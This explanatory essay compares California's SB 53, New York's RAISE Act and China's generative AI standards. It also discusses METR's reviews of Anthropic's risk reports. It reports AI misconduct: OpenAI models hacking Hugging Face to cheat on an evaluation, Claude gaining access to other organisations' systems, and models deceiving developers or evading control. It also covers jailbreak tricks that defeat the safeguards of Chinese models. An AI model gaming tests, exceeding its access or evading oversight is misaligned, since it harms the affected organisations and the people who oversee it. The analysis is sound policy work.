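A law that holds a developer to its own safety framework gives it good reason not to lie about its safety work, but also to promise less. California has had such a law since January 2026, but there is no good evidence yet that it has made developers test or protect their models better. Most of what outsiders know about how one developer's practice differs from its documents comes from reviewers the law didn't require the developer to let in.

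### What California requires

California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework for its most capable models. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, so the company has to address documents like NIST's framework but doesn't have to follow them. The framework must also describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, uses outside evaluators and protects model weights. The law doesn't set those thresholds.

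Three definitions determine how far the law reaches:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A large frontier developer has trained or started training such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.
- A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

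Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

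The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks from retaliation when they report breaches or serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But it doesn't offer them a share of any penalty, whereas the False Claims Act offered one to MORSECORP's head of security.

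### New York's version

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's law closely. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

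| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Regulator that can write detailed rules | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None in the Act itself |

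The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law drops that rule, so in New York, as in California, the developer decides how much risk is too much. The new office could still make New York's law stricter in practice if its rules specify what a framework must contain.

Federal law hasn't displaced either statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress could override state laws, and the idea is under discussion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked draft bill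 from Anthropic that would replace much of state law in this area with federal rules.

### Why a binding promise may become vaguer

Suppose a competitor is about to release a model, so a developer skips testing whether its own model can help with biological weapons. Whether the developer has broken SB 53 depends on what it wrote in its framework. The framework wordings below are invented.

| Wording in the framework | Has the developer broken its promise? |
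|---|---|
| "We will run this test before every release and hold back any model that scores above 20%." | Yes |
| "We will assess biological risks before every release." | Probably not, if it did some other assessment |
| "We may run further tests where appropriate." | No |

The conduct and the danger are the same in each case, but only the company that made the most useful promise is clearly at risk of a penalty. Before the law existed, a company that broke a specific promise risked little more than embarrassment. Now its lawyers have a reason to prefer the third wording. Cotra makes a related point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. A court would struggle to find a statement false if it is too vague to verify.

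The penalty is also small compared with what a developer saves by skipping real testing in the toy model, where empty paperwork costs $0.5 million and real testing costs $5 million. Even if the attorney general caught every breach, testing would be cheaper only if a skipped round counted as at least five separate violations. A large developer probably worries more about bad publicity than about the fine.

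A developer can also rewrite its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification. It could apparently weaken a requirement, release a model the next week and explain the change afterwards. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and nothing in the law prevented that.

There are decent reasons for this design. No technical standard for severe AI risks was ready for the legislature to adopt, and a framework that nobody could change would quickly go out of date. A company that weakens its framework must now give reasons, which critics can cite against it. The ban on misleading statements also covers what a developer says outside its framework about managing catastrophic risk. A company with a vague framework could therefore still break the law by exaggerating how rigorously it tests.

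### Have the frameworks become weaker?

No one appears to have systematically compared developers' frameworks from before and after January 2026. Repeating the grading that Stelling and colleagues did in 2025 would be a good start.

The nearest thing to a comparison is a complaint about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that the California Legislature lists among the sponsors of SB 53. In criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin says Anthropic was the first developer to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy. He says the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed this arrangement for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when doing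 so was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version.

If Calvin is right, the law holds Anthropic to the more modest document and leaves it free to change the more ambitious one, as the incentive would lead us to expect. But this is only one case, and Calvin is a critic. A company might also have good reason to keep experimental commitments out of a text that a court may have to interpret, and keeping two documents is probably better than deleting the ambitious one.

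### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards for models at that level, to stop them from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

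OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

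Calvin answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI accepted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies.

The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. A company that publishes its interpretation of its own framework alongside a model it wants to release has an obvious interest in a reading that permits the release. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether they should treat a safety framework the same way. If courts accepted any plausible reading the developer offered, developers would have an incentive to write ambiguous frameworks.

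No court has settled the question. The attorney general's office told *Fortune* that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Six months later, Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on OpenAI and SB 53 mentioned no case against the company, which suggests that none was public by then.

The complaint does show that the law gave outsiders grounds to allege a legal violation. In 2025 the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, still thinks the law sets a very low floor, because a company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as the company doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

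### When an escaped model isn't a reportable incident

The two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Their escape is close to what worried SB 53's drafters, yet OpenAI may not have had to report it to California. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether this case qualified.

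OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but a month after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for such incidents during training and testing, and to improve their security throughout development. It said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, told *Fortune* that these rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. A developer that has already paid for a safeguard benefits when a law makes its competitors pay for it too, even if the law is a good one.

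### Most new Claude models may fall below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes the training that follows the initial run. SB 53 also counts that training, so these models still fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

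Anthropic itself remains a large frontier developer if it has trained or begun training even one model above the threshold. "Most" implies that it has, and a commenter on the same post guesses that Fable and Mythos, its most capable released models, are above the line. The duties then divide as follows:

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it apply to a Claude model below 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Anthropic must have one, but the law requires it to cover only models above the threshold |
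| Publish a report when the model comes out | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Make no misleading statements about following the framework | Yes, because this duty concerns what the company says |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes for reports that the company broke the law; doubtful for a danger that comes only from this model |

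Anthropic can extend its framework to smaller models, and it has published safety reports for years without being legally required to. But a company that wanted to limit its legal exposure could restrict its framework to models above the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company whose largest model stayed just below that threshold would have none of these duties, however capable the model was.

The problem will grow as training becomes more efficient. The LessWrong commenter estimates, very roughly, that methods new in 2026 cut the computing power needed to a third. A model that would previously have taken 3 × 10^26 operations would then need only 10^26, which is right at the threshold. New York's law has the same weakness from the day it takes effect. The EU's AI Act is less exposed for now because it presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

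California planned for this. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The legislature could lower the computing-power threshold, although that would also cover older and weaker models. It could instead cover every general-purpose model from a developer above a certain revenue. Revenue would be easier to check, since companies' accountants already audit it and outsiders can only guess at computing power, but a small company with a very capable model would not be covered.

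### What reviewers found behind Anthropic's risk reports

METR has compared several of Anthropic's risk reports with evidence the public can't see. These reviews are the best available test of whether a developer's safety documents match what it does.

The first review, of Anthropic's February 2026 report, covered the risk that Claude models might automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence that appeared after the report. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had considered only what Anthropic presented. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

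The August report covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the unredacted report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mostly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

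Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even someone who read the whole public version carefully would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring.

METR had much more access when it returned to automated research in its November reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated research since its previous report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

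The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said that more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public sentence probably wouldn't count as misleading under SB 53, since the central estimate was below two, but it left out how close the estimate was.

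Readers can't check METR's reasoning either. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. SB 53 allows similar redactions for trade secrets, but the developer must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore ask for it later.

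Preparing for outside review has also led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it doesn't require the developer to use any.

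## How do recommended standards come to bind AI developers in China?

Recommended standards bind AI developers in China mainly because the internet regulator expects public AI services to be assessed against them before launch, so developers have to do a lot of testing that no statute specifies. But the tests mostly concern what a model writes and include little on weapons or loss of control.

### GB and GB/T

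China has mandatory national standards, numbered GB, and recommended ones, numbered GB/T. Under the National People's Congress's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), nobody may sell a product or provide a service that breaks a mandatory standard. The state merely "encourages" companies to adopt recommended ones. A recommended standard can still become binding in three ways:

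- A rule or an official procedure can call for it, as happened with generative AI.
- A contract can require it. Under Article 511 of the Civil Code, a recommended national standard can even fill a gap in a contract that leaves quality unclear, if no mandatory standard applies.
- A company can declare it. The Standardization Law requires companies to announce which standards they follow, and a company whose product falls short of a declared standard is liable under civil law.

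Declaration has the same weakness as California's law on safety frameworks, since a company that declares less has less to answer for.

### From technical document to national standard

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In February 2024 TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, this document set the criteria for the assessment.

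TC260-003 was a technical document, with less formal standing than a GB/T standard. But developers had to file their services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the document called for them to include an assessment against its requirements. A developer could depart from a requirement if it reported doing so, explained why, and proved that its own approach was equally safe. As with the EU's harmonised standards, using another approach was legal but probably more work.

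A revised text became a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in November 2025. Its introduction ties the standard to filing and registration (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The higher formal rank probably changed little for developers that already needed the assessment. Some changes in content matter more. For example, the test questions should now cover every language the service supports, which the 2024 version didn't specify.

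### The tests

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

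The developer writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out these risks. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including ordinary questions about China's history and political system. It then runs these tests:

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
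| Training data, with software | 10% of the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to risky questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to risky questions, with software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

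A text-only service needs at least 5,600 human judgements. The standard's pass marks make it much more definite than NIST's AI framework. The 2025 version puts the detailed methods in an appendix "for reference", but keeps the 90% mark for answers in the main text.

However, the 90% is an average. The appendix calls for at least 50 questions on each of the more political risks, and 50 is only 2.5% of a bank of 2,000. A model could give an unsafe answer to every question about terrorism and still pass comfortably.

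The developer also writes the test questions and may grade the answers itself. TC260-003 required three signatures on an in-house assessment, including the company's legal representative's, which at least made senior people answerable for it.

### Filing and registration

A developer files a service with the CAC. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed needs a lighter registration with a local office. By 31 October 2026, developers had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the CAC's notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Filings had nearly doubled in 11 months, from 663. Each app must display its model's name and the filing or registration number, so users can look for the number.

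Officials test models themselves as well as reading the developer's report. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that they were putting batches of their own questions to models before approving them, and that one company had failed its first attempt without a clear explanation. Testing a model is a much better check than reading a report about it. It is unclear how thorough the tests still are, since the CAC completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, about 15 a week, though local offices share the work.

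The law requires filing before launch, but some products evidently go online without it. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing AI labels. By July, officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to the CAC statement in 凤凰网's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026). That is over six times the number of filings and registrations in October. The CAC didn't publish a breakdown by offence, so it is unclear how many of these products had skipped filing. Huawei's app store now checks for filing and labels, which should be more effective than pursuing small developers one at a time.

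### The mandatory standard on labels

The labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, has no "/T" in its number and is mandatory. The government issued it in February 2025, and it took effect that September together with a set of labelling rules, the Measures. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* explains that the standard sets the format of the labels that the Measures require.

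A chatbot must visibly label its text or the screen around it, and a video must carry a notice on its opening frame. The service must also add metadata for software to read, stating that AI made the content, identifying the provider whose service produced it, and giving a reference number, according to 央视网's *人工智能生成合成内容标识、传播、审核等如何发展*. Platforms must check for labels, and nobody may maliciously remove them. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

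No published study appears to have measured how many services comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), part of an index comparing AI developers' safety, credits Chinese developers with watermarking because the law requires it, but a legal requirement doesn't show that the labels are there. Researchers could check fairly easily by generating a few hundred images on registered services and inspecting the files, then posting the images on social media to see whether the labels survive.

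Regulators acted on missing labels in the 2026 campaign, although again there is no separate count. They also enforced filing, which rests on a recommended standard. Whether the regulator checks may therefore matter more to a developer than whether a standard is GB or GB/T. In September the CAC moved on to false information, impersonation and harm to minors, according to 人民网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

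### How models score on the standard's own risks

Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, wrote 3,100 test cases from TC260-003's list of risks and ran them on seven Chinese models. Four of the models would have met the standard's pass mark, giving unsafe answers less than 10% of the time on average across four categories of risk. DeepSeek-R1 (22.5%), ByteDance's Doubao (about 19%) and Alibaba's QwQ-32B (26.6%) would have failed.

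DeepSeek-R1 did far worse in English, giving unsafe answers to about 62% of questions. We would expect this if developers had concentrated on the language officials were most likely to test, but it could also reflect less safety training in English for other reasons. Either way, the 2025 standard addresses a real gap by calling for questions in every supported language.

These results don't prove that anyone cheated on an assessment. The questions differed from the developers' own, and the models Ying and colleagues tested may not match the versions that developers filed. The models are also nearly two years old.

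A newer study, *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 models on 2,303 questions. Of these, 2,100 came from a test suite published by Fudan University and a state standards institute, both of which helped draft the standard. Alibaba's Qwen3 complied 98.0% of the time and Moonshot's Kimi K2 96.8%. But Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored 98.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 95.7%, although neither company had built its model to pass a Chinese filing. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the filing requirement made a model safer.

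The differences between categories are more informative. Chinese models had their largest lead on socialist core values and questions about China's constitution, and their smallest on commercial violations, where foreign developers face similar rules. This suggests that the Chinese rules change models, mostly where they require something developers wouldn't otherwise do.

Marking the answers also requires some judgement. When three legal experts marked the same 249 answers, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer marking its own model's answers could decide many of the doubtful cases in its own favour.

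### Weapons and loss of control

TC260-003 told developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. It included no test for any of these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

Instructions for a weapon could still count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, so a developer might well include questions about weapons in its question bank. But the standard doesn't call for testing how much a model could help a capable attacker. An agent that escapes its test environment would also be hard to catch with a question bank, because the danger lies in its actions. And since the standard covers services offered to the public, a developer could use a dangerous model internally without filing it.

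Other Chinese documents give these risks more attention but are not binding. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the framework also lists agents among the risks but has not yet led to a legal instrument for them, and that China still has no general AI law. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary framework for developers that sets "red lines" for severe risks.

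Some developers work to prevent misuse anyway. In its statement on the campaign, the CAC credits MiniMax with blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, but it gives no test results. The government could probably require tests for severe risks by adding them to the filing procedure, as it did with TC260-003, without waiting for a general AI law.

### Real testing, or training for the test?

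The case for checking before launch is that a developer must run the tests to enter the market. In the toy model, a developer that ignores the standard then stands to lose the whole Chinese market, and invented results are more likely to be exposed if officials question the AI model themselves. Cui and colleagues' results give this view some support. When they told models to adopt a dangerous persona and forbade them to refuse, Chinese models still complied with the standard 90.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for foreign ones. Models that had only memorised answers to familiar questions would presumably have done worse.

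The opposing view is that developers learn to pass a predictable test. The standard suggests using the question bank to improve the model, then testing it again. If a developer reuses the same questions, the second score is weak evidence of how the model handles new ones. The standard partly guards against this by calling for monthly updates, but the developer writes those too. Cui and colleagues think some models that refuse often but still comply poorly rely on "rigid heuristics". In Ying and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 came close to the pass mark's limit on plain questions, but gave unsafe answers 95% to 100% of the time in many categories once the prompts included common tricks for bypassing safeguards. Tencent's Hunyuan did so only 1.9% of the time, so two developers under the same rules built very different protections.

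Competition may also weaken the tests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that the standard's stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese developers release new models so quickly.

I think both views are partly right. Training a model on thousands of varied questions about pornography or discrimination changes how it answers the public, even if the developer only wants to pass the test, so it does help with content risks. It protects much less against a determined attacker, who can keep rewording a request until something works. To learn which developers had gone beyond the familiar questions, a regulator could keep a secret question bank, add attempts to get around the safeguards, and publish how far each model's score fell.
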